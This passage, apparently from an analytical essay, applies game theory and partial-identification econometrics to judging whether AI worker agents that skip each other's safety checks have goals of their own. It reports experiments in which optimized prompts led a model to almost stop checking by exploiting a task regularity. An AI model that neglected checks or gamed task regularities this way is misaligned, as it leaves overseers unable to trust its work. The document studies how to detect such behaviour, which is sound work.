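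The estimate depends on the selection rule. Pessimistic agents never take part, so their record carries no information about λ. Optimistic agents take part whenever doing so is an equilibrium, so the share of rounds in which they take part equals λ. If agents take part in only a fraction q of the rounds where doing so is an equilibrium, the share equals q × λ, and the outsider cannot separate q from λ. A share of 30% could mean that λ is 0.3 and the agents are always optimistic, or that λ is 0.6 and they are optimistic half the time. The outsider can conclude only that λ is at least 0.3. De Paula's (2012) survey of the field, *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, derives the same kind of bound for a version in which each agent has its own separate cost. In that version, the lower limit is the square root of the share, or about 0.55.

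The same is true of the checking game if the cost of a check varies. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.30, and the manager cannot see it. Both agents checking is an equilibrium when the cost is at most 0.15, which is true of half the tasks. Incentives alone therefore allow the agents to check in any share of tasks from none to half. A long record with checks in 20% or 40% of tasks is consistent with equilibrium, but one with checks in 70% is not, because in many of those tasks each agent would have earned more by working locally.

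Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, called a model of this kind incomplete and distinguished it from an incoherent model, which has no consistent solution in some circumstances. Li and Henry (2026), in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models*, described the general form of an incomplete model. It specifies the probability of the circumstances and the outcomes possible in each, but not the probability of each possible outcome. One set of payoffs is therefore compatible with many probability distributions over outcomes, and an observed distribution can be compatible with many sets of payoffs. If no payoffs fit the observed distribution, the researcher should reject the model.

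Some economists claim that models with multiple equilibria have no testable implications. The claim, which Cooper examines, is too strong for Jovanovic's game but nearly true of another of Cooper's examples. In that example, each member of a group chooses an effort level between 0 and 1 and earns *a* times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Whenever *a* exceeds 1, every common level of effort is an equilibrium. Groups that settle at 0.2 and 0.9 may therefore have identical incentives, and raising *a* from 2 to 10 does not change which levels are possible. So if the quality of a job depends on its weakest contributor, low effort is almost no evidence of how well the organization rewards the work.

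### One team that does not check

A manager who can put some limits on the selection rule can do better than this. Suppose the manager begins with a 10% probability that the agents have a goal of saving effort, and believes that agents with this goal would both work locally with probability 0.9. For agents that follow incentives alone, the manager cannot name a single probability, but experience with similar teams suggests that it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

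The likelihood ratio is then between 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6) and 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2). A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives a probability of 14%, and multiplying by 4.5 gives 33%. The manager should be more suspicious than before, but should still think it more likely that the agents have no such goal.

The result depends heavily on what the manager assumes about agents that have no goal of their own:

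| Assumption about agents that follow incentives alone | Probability that both work locally | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an own goal, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.9 upward | 9% upward |
| Limits drawn from experience | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 14% to 33% |
| They nearly always reach the better-paying equilibrium | 0.02 | 45 | 83% |
| They nearly always take the safer action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 9% |

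A bad equilibrium provides no evidence about agents' goals if the manager knows nothing about how agents choose between equilibria, because the ratio can then be slightly below 1 or arbitrarily high. But managers rarely know nothing about this. Anyone who has watched similar agents, or measured how often they reach each outcome, can rule out some selection rules, and the observation then provides some evidence about goals.

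The arithmetic shows that the outcome can be strong evidence about the agents' goals once a selection rule is assumed, but that strength comes from the rule, and the team's record does not show which rule is correct. The last two rows use rules that game theorists have seriously defended, yet they lead to opposite conclusions. Kaido and Molinari similarly warn in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) that different plausible rules can lead to notably different conclusions about how firms compete. De Paula adds that a wrong rule also distorts the estimates of everything else in the model.

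Even a selection rule that has held so far may stop holding after a change of policy. The survey quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who argued that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them all to expect it and so bring it about. A new sentence in AI workers' instructions might do this. A rule the manager measured under the old instructions would then be a poor guide to what incentives alone would produce under the new ones.

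The evidence from a single team is therefore usually weak. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes how to report such results honestly by starting from the weakest assumptions and showing how each further assumption narrows the answer. Molinari also quotes a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing assumptions because they give a definite answer.

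A manager who compares two hypotheses can still be misled if both are wrong. In another of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method rewrote the agents' prompts to raise their score. With the new prompts, a model called Muse Spark 1.1 cut its checking from 51.1% to 0.3%, yet its teams' success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%. The new prompts relied on a regularity in the tasks, where the option that looked most valuable was always the hazardous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the regularity and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. These agents could succeed without checking while the regularity held, so the payoffs of the checking game no longer described their situation. An observer who measured only how often they checked might have blamed a bad equilibrium or a wish to save effort.

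### Goals can leave several equilibria too

The figure of 0.9 also rests on an unstated assumption that a goal of saving effort nearly always leads to neglect. At a cost of 0.10, an agent whose partner checks gains 0.05 by checking too. If the agent dislikes the effort of checking as much as losing 0.03 points, it still gains 0.02, and both equilibria remain. Local work becomes dominant only if that dislike is worth more than 0.05 points.

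Suppose the manager thinks that if the agents have a goal of saving effort, it is as likely to be strong enough to rule out checking as it is to be too weak to do so. Agents with the strong goal always work locally. Agents with the weak goal still have two equilibria, and the manager again gives local work a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Under the own-goals hypothesis, the probability of local work is then between 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.9. The likelihood ratio can be as low as 1, which would make the observation uninformative, or as high as 4. If agents with the weak goal choose between the equilibria exactly as agents without the goal do, the ratio is between 1.33 and 3.

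Benign goals have the same property. Suppose each agent cares about its partner's safety, which makes a check worth an extra 0.30 to it. An agent that checks alone then gets 0.20 in total, less than the 0.35 from local work. Two agents that care about each other can therefore remain in an equilibrium where neither checks. The concern would have to be worth more than 0.45 to make checking worthwhile whatever the partner does.

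Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior, face this problem. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an observer who sees both players hunt the stag in a stag hunt. Many reward functions fit this observation, including some that would give the game different equilibria. Similarly, mutual checking in the checking game fits the payoffs in the table, but it also fits agents that would check regardless of what their partners did. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise treats each agent's reward as one of a set of possibilities, and recommends observing agents in several environments to shrink the set.

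Regrouping the agents is one way to do that. With three agents and a two-player game, an observer can watch three pairs, and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the observer can rule out a candidate reward that explains one pair's behavior but not another's. However, the method assumes that agents choose with some randomness and that this leaves only one equilibrium for any given rewards. In the checking game, that would require a lot of randomness, because agents that nearly always take the better action would still have one equilibrium close to mutual checking and another close to mutual neglect.

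### Tests that hold under any selection rule

Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, ask what a researcher can establish without choosing a selection rule. For each hypothesis, the researcher specifies the probabilities of unobserved circumstances, such as the agents' true costs, and the outcomes possible in each. Every selection rule then produces a distribution over outcomes, so each hypothesis corresponds to a set of distributions. The lowest probability an event can have under a hypothesis is the total probability of the circumstances in which every possible outcome belongs to that event.

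An ordinary statistical test limits the false-alarm rate, the chance of rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true. Among tests that meet this limit, the researcher wants the one with the most power, the chance of rejecting the starting hypothesis when the alternative is true. Kaido and Zhang require the limit to hold under every selection rule compatible with the starting hypothesis. They rank tests by their power guarantee, the lowest power across all selection rules compatible with the alternative.

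The best test by this standard uses a least favorable pair, with one distribution from each set. The distribution from the starting hypothesis makes false alarms as frequent as they can be, and the one from the alternative makes detection as rare as it can be. These are roughly the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart. Kaido and Zhang show how to compute them by minimizing a measure of the difference between them. The researcher then runs an ordinary likelihood-ratio test as if these two were the only candidates.

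In the manager's example, the least favorable pair gives local work a probability of 0.6 under incentives alone and the original 0.9 if the agents have the goal. The ratio of 1.5 is the bottom of the range in the Bayesian calculation. Observing a single team therefore provides little evidence. To keep false alarms to 5%, the manager could accuse only one in twelve of the teams that neglect their checks, chosen at random, since 0.6 / 12 is 0.05. This would catch agents with the goal only 7.5% of the time.

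Without the limits on selection, even that small advantage disappears. Incentives alone could then also give local work a probability of 0.9, so the two hypotheses share a distribution. A valid test raises the alarm at most 5% of the time under that distribution, because incentives alone might have produced it. Agents with the goal can produce it too, so the test might detect them no more than 5% of the time. The manager could match this guarantee by ignoring the agents' conduct and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. Kaido and Zhang say that such an alternative is not robustly testable. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two hypotheses can share a distribution for a long record as well as for a single team.

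Robust testability can depend on the size of the effect. In another of their examples, people work in whichever of two sectors offers them good prospects, and the theory leaves open what they do if both sectors do. One sixth of people have good prospects only in sector A, and another sixth have them in both, so the share working in sector A can be anything from one sixth to one third. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that more people have good prospects only in sector A. If that group is no more than a third of the population, the researcher may observe a share that the original population could also have produced. A test can therefore guarantee some power only once the group has more than doubled. A goal of saving effort must also have a large enough effect to be robustly testable. If incentives alone could lead as many as 60% of teams to neglect their checks, the goal must raise the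 rate above 60% under every selection rule, and a mixture of strong and weak goals might not do so.

### Features that selection cannot change

A researcher can sometimes base the test on a part of the data that does not depend on the selection rule. Kaido and Zhang illustrate this with two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. A firm's profit depends on local conditions that the researcher cannot see, and may be lower if the other firm enters too. In some markets, either firm could make money alone, but neither could if both entered. These markets have two equilibria, each with a different firm as the monopolist. The selection rule determines which firm enters, but exactly one firm enters in either case.

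The researcher wants to know whether the firms affect each other's profits. If they do not, and each firm independently finds half of all markets profitable, both firms enter a third of the markets with at least one entrant. If competition reduces profits, the share is smaller. In Kaido and Zhang's model, where unobserved conditions follow a standard normal distribution, a loss of one standard deviation lowers the share from 33% to about 3%. The researcher can therefore test for competition by counting the markets with two firms, ignoring which firm serves the others. Kaido and Zhang prove that, given the number of markets with at least one entrant, no other test with the same false-alarm rate guarantees higher power against losses that are equal for the two firms.

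The job where a single check uncovers both hazards has the same structure for AI workers. Either agent could end up as the one that checks, so the number of checkers is informative about the agents' goals, but the identity of the checker is not. If both agents settle into checking, or neither does, their behavior is not an equilibrium of a single round with the assigned payoffs.

In the original checking game, counting checkers does not help, because one equilibrium has two and the other has none. De Paula notes the same difficulty in Jovanovic's game, where combining the outcomes that can replace each other leaves a single category with probability 1. Tamer's solution is to look for circumstances in which every player but one has a dominant action, so that only one player's choice is in doubt. De Paula gives the example of the airline industry. Southwest rarely serves long routes, so a researcher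 can study the larger carriers' decisions on those routes with little need to guess what Southwest expects of them. Malenfant used a scripted partner for the same purpose in a laboratory.

### Ten teams that share one convention

Ten neglectful teams give a manager more evidence than one does, though perhaps not much more. But if the teams are independent, each contributes a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5, so the combined ratio is at least 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises the probability that the agents have a goal of their own from 10% to about 86.5% or more.

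Now suppose that all ten teams run the same model with the same instructions, and that whatever leads one team to a given equilibrium leads the others there too. They then share a single convention, a pattern that persists because each agent has learned to expect it or to treat it as normal. The probability that this convention is neglect may be 0.6 if the agents respond only to incentives and 0.9 if they have a goal of their own. Observing neglect in all ten teams then gives the same likelihood ratio as observing it in one team, 1.5, so the probability that the agents have a goal of their own is 14%.

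It is reasonable to expect AI workers to share conventions. Economists often assume that the same equilibrium occurs in every game they observe, and de Paula considers this realistic when the players come from a population with common norms. Copies of one model have more in common than the members of most human populations. The assumption makes payoffs easier to estimate, because economists don't have to allow for different equilibria in different games, but the games then provide less evidence about why the players chose that equilibrium.

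A manager who wrongly treats the ten teams as independent might conclude that the agents have a goal of their own if at least nine teams neglect their checks. If the teams were independent, this rule would give a false alarm at most 4.6% of the time and detect such a goal 74% of the time. If the teams all share one convention, it can give a false alarm 60% of the time.

Kaido and Zhang found a milder form of the same error in simulations of their entry game. They tested which of two firms loses more when both enter, and used a single random draw to select the equilibrium in every market that had two. A standard test that assumed a separate draw for each market should have given false alarms in 5% of simulations, but gave them in 6.4% with 100 markets and 16.6% with 1,000, so more data made it less reliable. The robust test gave false alarms about 3% of the time in both cases.

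Their main theorem shows when evidence from many cases accumulates. If the unobserved circumstances are independent from case to case, the least favorable distributions for the whole record are the products of those for the individual cases, however closely the selection rules are linked. Suppose the 60% ceiling on neglect came instead from each team independently having a 40% chance of a contract that makes checking dominant. Under such a contract, agents that follow incentives alone would do the checks regardless of convention. The chance that all ten teams of such agents neglect checks is then at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, even if they share every habit. The manager's original ceiling was a guess about the convention, so it stays at 60% however many teams follow that convention.

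The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of separate conventions. Starting from a prior probability of 10%, and with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each group, the manager would need six independent groups of neglectful teams before it became more likely than not that the agents had a goal of their own. Teams built on different models or with separate histories provide more evidence than additional copies do.

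Disagreement among similar teams is more informative than agreement, because it shows that identical agents under identical incentives can reach both outcomes. A goal strong enough to make local work dominant should have prevented one of them. Suppose one independent team checks. If incentives alone give checking a probability of 0.4, the likelihood ratio for that team is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The odds that the agents have a goal of their own then fall by a factor of four, which more than cancels the evidence from three neglectful teams at a ratio of 1.5 each. If incentives alone give checking a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125, and the odds fall by a factor of eight, which more than cancels the evidence from one neglectful team at a ratio of 4.5. De Paula observes that multiple equilibria can sometimes help researchers in this way, because they create variation in the data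 that a single equilibrium would not.

### Conduct outside every equilibrium

The best evidence about agents' goals comes from behavior that no rule for selecting among equilibria could produce, such as one agent persistently checking while its partner persistently works locally. With a checking cost of 0.10, the lone checker gives up 0.45 a round. If it understands the game and is acting on purpose, it must value something other than its assigned payoff at least that much.

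The same record also gives some evidence about the partner, though less. An agent that can count on its colleague to check loses only 0.05 a round by working locally. A slight wish to avoid effort would explain this choice, but so might inattention to such a small difference. Play in this game can therefore show strong concern for others more clearly than laziness. Two lazy agents produce mutual neglect, which is always an equilibrium.

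How long an agent keeps checking alone matters because incentives can explain some lone checks. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each agent checks alone in 9% of rounds. An agent might also check alone for a while as part of a plan that leads to mutual checking later. Such a plan can last only so long, because the agent can earn at most 0.55 a round afterward. With a discount factor of 0.95, seven rounds of lone checking followed by mutual checking forever are worth slightly more to the agent than local work throughout, but eight rounds are worth less. At that discount factor, the agent's incentives could not explain a plan made at the start to check alone for twenty rounds.

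An agent whose behavior lies outside every equilibrium may still not have the goal that an observer first thinks of. It might misread the payoffs, choose partly at random or follow a habit from training. Claude Fable 5 kept checking at a loss when its partner followed a script, and Malenfant's tests of whether the models understood the payoffs make misreading an unlikely explanation. But when every agent was free to choose and checking cost 0.10, Fable 5 checked only 26.7% of the time. A goal that seems to explain an agent's behavior in one setting may therefore predict its behavior poorly in another.

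## Theories of which equilibrium will be played

A manager who sees two AI workers neglect their checks needs to know how often agents with no goals of their own would do the same. Theories of equilibrium selection offer an answer by predicting which equilibrium the agents will play. Each bases its prediction on some feature of the situation, such as the payoffs, the agents' doubts about one another or the group's past. For the checking game at a cost of 0.10, one theory predicts mutual checking, several predict mutual local work, and the predictions of others depend on facts that are not in the payoff table.

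### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. In the checking game, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is mutual checking, which pays each agent 0.55 instead of 0.35. One argument for expecting agents to play it comes from Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the agents could talk, they would agree to check, and since both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, find this unconvincing because it nearly assumes that the group reasons as one. They want an explanation that starts from each player's individual reasons for acting.

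Talking might not help the agents coordinate much. An agent that plans to work locally earns 0.50 if its partner checks and 0.35 if its partner doesn't, so it would also promise to check, to get its partner to do so. Robert Aumann made this point about games with this structure in 1990.

Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even after talking it over. The checking game has the same ratio of gain to loss. Compared with local work, a check gains 0.05 if the partner also checks and loses 0.45 if not.

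John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built this kind of caution into risk dominance, which they set out in a 1988 book. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, checking earns 0.225 on average and local work earns 0.425, so mutual local work is risk-dominant. An agent should check only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to check.

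Harsanyi and Selten reach the same answer by imagining an observer. The observer does not know how confident each agent is that its partner will check, and treats every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since an agent checks only when its confidence exceeds 0.90, the observer expects each agent to check with probability 0.10. The agents then adopt this forecast, and their best response to a partner who checks with probability 0.10 is to work locally.

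A larger team reward could reverse the result. If *w* is each agent's half of the reward, checking is the better choice when the partner's probability of checking exceeds 0.45 / *w*. That threshold drops below one half only if *w* exceeds 0.90. Mutual checking is already an equilibrium when *w* is 0.45, so the reward would have to be more than twice as large to make checking the safer choice.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory puts payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance when the two conflict, so it selects checking. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew this priority was hard to justify, and Harsanyi later abandoned it in favor of risk dominance.

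### Small doubts about the payoffs

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson start from a more basic assumption and derive something close to the belief that a partner's two actions are equally likely. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. The players then rule out dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative, and repeat this with the strategies that remain. For two players with two actions each, only the risk-dominant action survives as the errors shrink toward zero.

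The checking game shows how this works if the agents are slightly unsure of the cost of a check. At any cost above 0.15, local work is dominant. An agent whose estimate is just under 0.15 thinks there is about an even chance that its partner's estimate is higher than its own, so it expects its partner to work locally with a probability of nearly one half or more. At that cost, even a small chance that the partner works locally makes checking the worse choice, so the agent works locally too. The same argument then applies to slightly lower estimates, and it can be repeated down to estimates below the actual cost of 0.10, so the agents work locally at that cost as well.

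The first chain of reasoning stops only when the cost is −0.10, meaning that the organization pays a bonus of 0.10 for each check. At that bonus, an agent is indifferent between checking and not checking if its partner has an even chance of checking. If bonuses above 0.35 are also possible, a second chain of reasoning starts from them, because an agent paid that much gains by checking even if its partner doesn't. That chain makes checking the only choice at every bonus above 0.10. Without the errors, both equilibria would exist at every cost from a bonus of 0.35 to a charge of 0.15.

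The theory's predictions are less definite when agents have more options, such as no review, a quick review and a thorough one. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, for any number of players and actions, a single outcome still survives if a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. But which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. To predict it, a manager would then have to know both the payoffs and how the agents misread them.

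Doubt about the size of the group can also leave only one equilibrium. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, consider people deciding whether to subscribe to a platform for conversation in a foreign language. One in seven always subscribes and one in seven never does. For the rest, staying out is worth 0.6, and subscribing is worth 1 if anyone else subscribes and 0 otherwise. They stay out if the expected group size is below about 1.07 and subscribe if it is above about 6.41. In between, both outcomes are equilibria. If each person has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the expected size, only one outcome remains, and people switch to subscribing when the expected size is about two.

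A larger group makes the risky choice safer on the platform, where an agent needs only one other to make the same choice. It makes the risky choice less safe in the checking game, where a single lapse spoils the team's reward.

### Rare mistakes and attitudes to risk

Stochastic stability requires almost no reasoning from agents, whereas global games require long chains of reasoning about what others have observed. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, developed the idea in 1993 papers. It describes a population whose members repeatedly meet at random. From time to time a member reconsiders its action, usually choosing whatever does best against the current mix of actions but occasionally choosing the other action by mistake. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes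 become vanishingly rare.

Suppose 100 agents play the checking game. If they all work locally, it takes 90 mistakes before checking is as good as local work, whereas if they all check, it takes only 10 mistakes before local work is as good as checking. As mistakes become rarer, 90 mistakes become far less likely relative to 10, and the population spends nearly all its time in local work.

This prediction may take a very long time to come true. If all 100 agents chose every round and each erred independently 1% of the time, ten or more would err in the same round about once in 13 million rounds. A population that started out checking could therefore keep checking for as long as the organization exists.

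The assumption of independent mistakes is also doubtful for AI workers, because copies of one model may all misread the same instruction at once. Ninety simultaneous mistakes might then be almost as common as ten. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997) describes a related criticism by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed that if the rate of mistakes depends on what the population is currently doing, the theory can select any of the equilibria.

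The usual version of the theory assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. In September 2026, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, dropped that assumption. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at

(1 / β) × ln E[exp(βR)],

where E means the average over what the partner might do. When β is close to zero, this is just the average payoff. A positive β puts extra weight on good results, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative β puts extra weight on bad ones.

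Mohammadi and colleagues proved that risk attitude decides the outcome in symmetric two-action games when the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, the one whose action has the better worst case. A large enough population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if β is above some threshold, and on the maximin equilibrium if β is below it. The two equilibria differ in the checking game, where the worst result is −0.10 for a check and 0.35 for local work. If the same equilibrium were both payoff-dominant and maximin, the agents would reach it whatever their attitude to risk.

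For the checking game, their formula gives the usual threshold of 0.90 at β = 0. The threshold falls as β rises and reaches one half at a β of about 6.26, where the population switches to checking. This value assumes that agents err at a constant rate. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the switch may come at a different β. An agent with β = 6.26 would value an even chance of −0.10 or 0.55 at 0.44, nearly twice the average of 0.225. So risk-seeking can produce mutual checking with no change in the scoring, but only if it is strong.

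### Labels and history

None of the theories so far uses the names of the actions. Schelling thought that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, possibly for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. In an experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues, many people asked to name any year gave the year of their birth. When others were paid to give the same answer as a stranger, most chose 1990, the year of the experiment.

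The payoffs of the checking game therefore do not determine its focal point. Checking may stand out if the agents' instructions open with the words "review every change", while local work may stand out if they open with a target for closed tickets. Copies of one model should be good at this kind of coordination, because whatever stands out to one will probably stand out to the others. Schelling, whom Crawford quotes, thought it futile to try to derive a focal point from the payoff table, and compared this to trying to show by logic alone that people will laugh at a given joke.

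A group's history can have the same effect as a label. In the simplest learning theories, agents expect others to do roughly what they did last time and respond accordingly. Under these theories, a population playing the checking game ends up with mutual checking if more than 90% of its members begin by checking, and with local work if fewer do. The equilibrium it reaches therefore depends on how agents played in the first few rounds, which may have been accidental.

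### Where the theories agree

For two agents and two actions, risk dominance, global games and stochastic stability with risk-neutral agents all select the same equilibrium. This is essentially because each favors the action that remains best under the wider range of beliefs about the partner. In the checking game, payoff dominance selects the same equilibrium as these three only if each agent's half of the team reward exceeds 0.90. Labels and history can favor either equilibrium.

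The agreement does not hold in larger groups, such as the team of ten in which each colleague must be about 98.8% likely to check. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four ways of extending risk dominance to stag hunts with many players and found that in general all four differ from one another. The table shows the result of each for the checking game, and its last column gives how large each agent's share of the team reward would have to be before a team of ten checks.

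| Method | How an agent assesses its nine colleagues | Share needed with 2 agents | Share needed with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | All nine will act alike, as a single partner would | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | Each will act independently, as the imagined observer forecasts | 0.90 | 2.56 |
| Global games | Any number of them, from none to nine, is equally likely to check | 0.90 | 4.50 |
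| Güth and Kalkofen | Each is independently as likely to check as not | 0.90 | 230.40 |

At the actual share of 0.50, all four methods select local work, so their disagreement would affect a manager who wanted to know how much to pay, but not one who only wanted a prediction. The methods differ mainly in whether they treat colleagues' choices as linked. If ten copies of a model reliably act alike, Güth's low figure may be the relevant one, even though van Damme and Carlsson find it counterintuitive that group size should make no difference.

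### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known test of these theories on people comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. A player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

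If everyone chose an effort of 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10. Any level of effort was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. The players could not talk, but the experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round. The players also played the game in pairs, with a new partner each round.

Crawford, who used the data to compare the theories, reports that 31% of first choices in the large groups were 7 and only 2% were 1. Effort in these groups still fell toward the lowest level. In the pairs, 37% began at 7, and effort levels converged very slowly, with little or no trend up or down.

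The same arithmetic as in the checking game helps explain the difference. An extra unit of effort costs $0.10 and returns $0.20 if everyone else also provides it, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they all do is above 50%. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to provide it, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be more than 95% likely to do so. The threshold for two agents in the checking game is 90%, so their problem is nearly as hard as the large group's.

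No theory did well on both the first choices and the final ones. Payoff dominance selects an effort of 7, which matched 31% of first choices in the large groups but not their final choices. Risk dominance selects 1, which almost nobody chose at first but which matched the final choices. In the pairs, risk dominance is neutral, and Harsanyi and Selten's procedure then selects 4, which 17% of people chose at first. Random guessing among the seven levels would be right 14% of the time.

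Stochastic stability correctly separates the large groups from the pairs, selecting the lowest effort for the large groups and allowing every level for the pairs. But Crawford points out that its prediction is the same for any group size as long as the lowest effort sets the whole group's payoff. He also doubts that global games describe these players, because the games require reasoning far beyond what people usually show in experiments. That objection may be weaker for language models that can do such reasoning, though an agent might not do it during an ordinary job.

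History mattered most in a second set of experiments, reported in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991). Groups of nine people again chose efforts from 1 to 7, but their payoffs depended on the group's median effort. Every group settled at the median of its own first round. That level varied between groups playing the same game and was usually inefficient.

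Crawford explains both sets of results with a single model of learning. People move part of the way toward the last announced result, but they differ in how far they move, and these differences shrink with experience. The median smooths out these differences and so stays where it began, but one person who undershoots is enough to lower the minimum. The minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it could still fall. The model fits the data better than the other theories, but Crawford had to use those same experiments to estimate how much people differed. Predicting the behavior of AI workers would require similar measurements of them.

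### What the selected equilibrium reveals

An observer can learn different things from the outcome under each theory. Under payoff dominance, two agents will both check whenever mutual checking is an equilibrium for them. If both neglect their checks, at least one of them must therefore dislike checking by more than 0.05 points. If both check, the observer learns little about their goals, since agents without goals of their own would do the same.

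Risk dominance leads to the opposite conclusion. It predicts that agents without goals of their own will work locally, and so will agents that value a check for its own sake at less than 0.20 points. Neglecting checks is therefore weak evidence about agents' goals, but mutual checking is strong evidence, because agents that cared only about their average score would not have chosen it.

The outcome is also rough evidence about an agent's beliefs. If an agent without goals of its own works locally, it presumably thinks its partner is less than 90% likely to check. Its estimate could be 85% or zero, since it would work locally in either case.

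An agent's choice of whether to join a team can reveal what it expects the other members to do. In a 1993 experiment that Crawford describes, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil let 18 people bid each round for nine places in the median game. In all eight groups, the price rose to a level that players could recover only at the most efficient equilibrium, and the groups reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. All six groups that played without an auction had ended at inefficient equilibria. The bids showed everyone that the players who stayed in the auction expected high effort.

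AI workers could reveal their expectations in a similar way. Suppose an agent joins the checking game when it could have taken another job with a guaranteed score of 0.52. Local work never scores more than 0.50, so if the agent cares only about its average score, it must intend to check. It must also think its partner is more than 95% likely to check, since checking would otherwise average less than 0.52.

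Attitude to risk complicates this reading. A strongly risk-seeking agent might join the team and check even if it had much less confidence in its partner. Such an agent pursues only its assigned payoff, so in one sense it has no goal of its own. But it gives up some of its average score for a chance at a high one, which an organization that judges agents by their averages did not ask for. Its behavior would look like concern for its partner's safety, but the manager would be wrong to expect it to protect a partner in a game where protecting the partner was the cautious choice.

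If labels or history selected the equilibrium, the outcome is almost no evidence of what any agent wants. It reflects what the agents had in common, such as a phrase in their instructions or a bad first week. But long persistence does not prove that history is responsible. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli observes that a group may keep playing the same inefficient equilibrium because it is trapped by precedent, or because its members have a lasting trait, such as risk aversion, that leads them back to it. A fresh start would help only if precedent is the cause.

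### A goal, a belief or a habit

Training can also make a model lean toward one equilibrium, so that its copies usually check, or usually don't, when both are possible. A manager might reasonably call this a goal. Developers do train models to hold particular values, and a model that values a colleague's safety would lean toward checking. This reading is most persuasive when the model keeps its leaning even when that lowers its payoff, as Claude Fable 5 did by continuing to check in Malenfant's scripted games. An agent with a goal should also look for another way to achieve it when the usual one is unavailable, such as warning a colleague directly if it cannot run a check.

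The argument for calling the leaning a belief is that a small difference in expectations can produce it. An agent that thinks its partner is 92% likely to check should check, and one that thinks its partner is 88% likely to check should not, even if both agents want the same things. A model trained mostly alongside careful partners could carry the higher estimate into every new team. Its leaning should disappear once it learns that its current partner is careless. However, a belief could not explain Fable 5's checking in the scripted games, because the script had already fixed the partner's actions.

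Habit is the simplest of the three explanations. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earned a reward, and the model need not represent why they earned it. An agent with a habit of checking would respond little to the price of a check or to news about its partner. Crawford discusses a similar theory of human learning, by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, in which players repeat actions that have earned rewards without working out a best response. People in the minimum-effort games adjusted about ten times faster than this theory predicted, because they understood how their payoffs worked. This gives some reason to doubt that habit explains the behavior of agents that can answer every question about their payoffs. But agents may not act on what they understand, and Fable 5 hardly responded to the payoffs even though it understood them perfectly. As Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) note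 in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, none of the selection theories establishes that language models form expectations the way the theories assume.

When both outcomes are equilibria, an agent's tendency toward one of them is poor evidence of a goal. Once the agents have settled on either outcome, each is doing what earns it the most, so its behavior doesn't show that it would give anything up for that outcome. A belief or a habit could explain the tendency equally well. There is better reason to call it a goal if the agent keeps to it at a known loss and adapts its methods to do so.

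### A deviation also tests the theory

A manager who adopts one of these theories gets a single prediction, which the incentive-only model could not give. Under risk dominance, for example, agents without goals of their own should nearly always work locally. If the manager then sees two agents checking each other's work, either the agents have a goal of their own or the theory is wrong.

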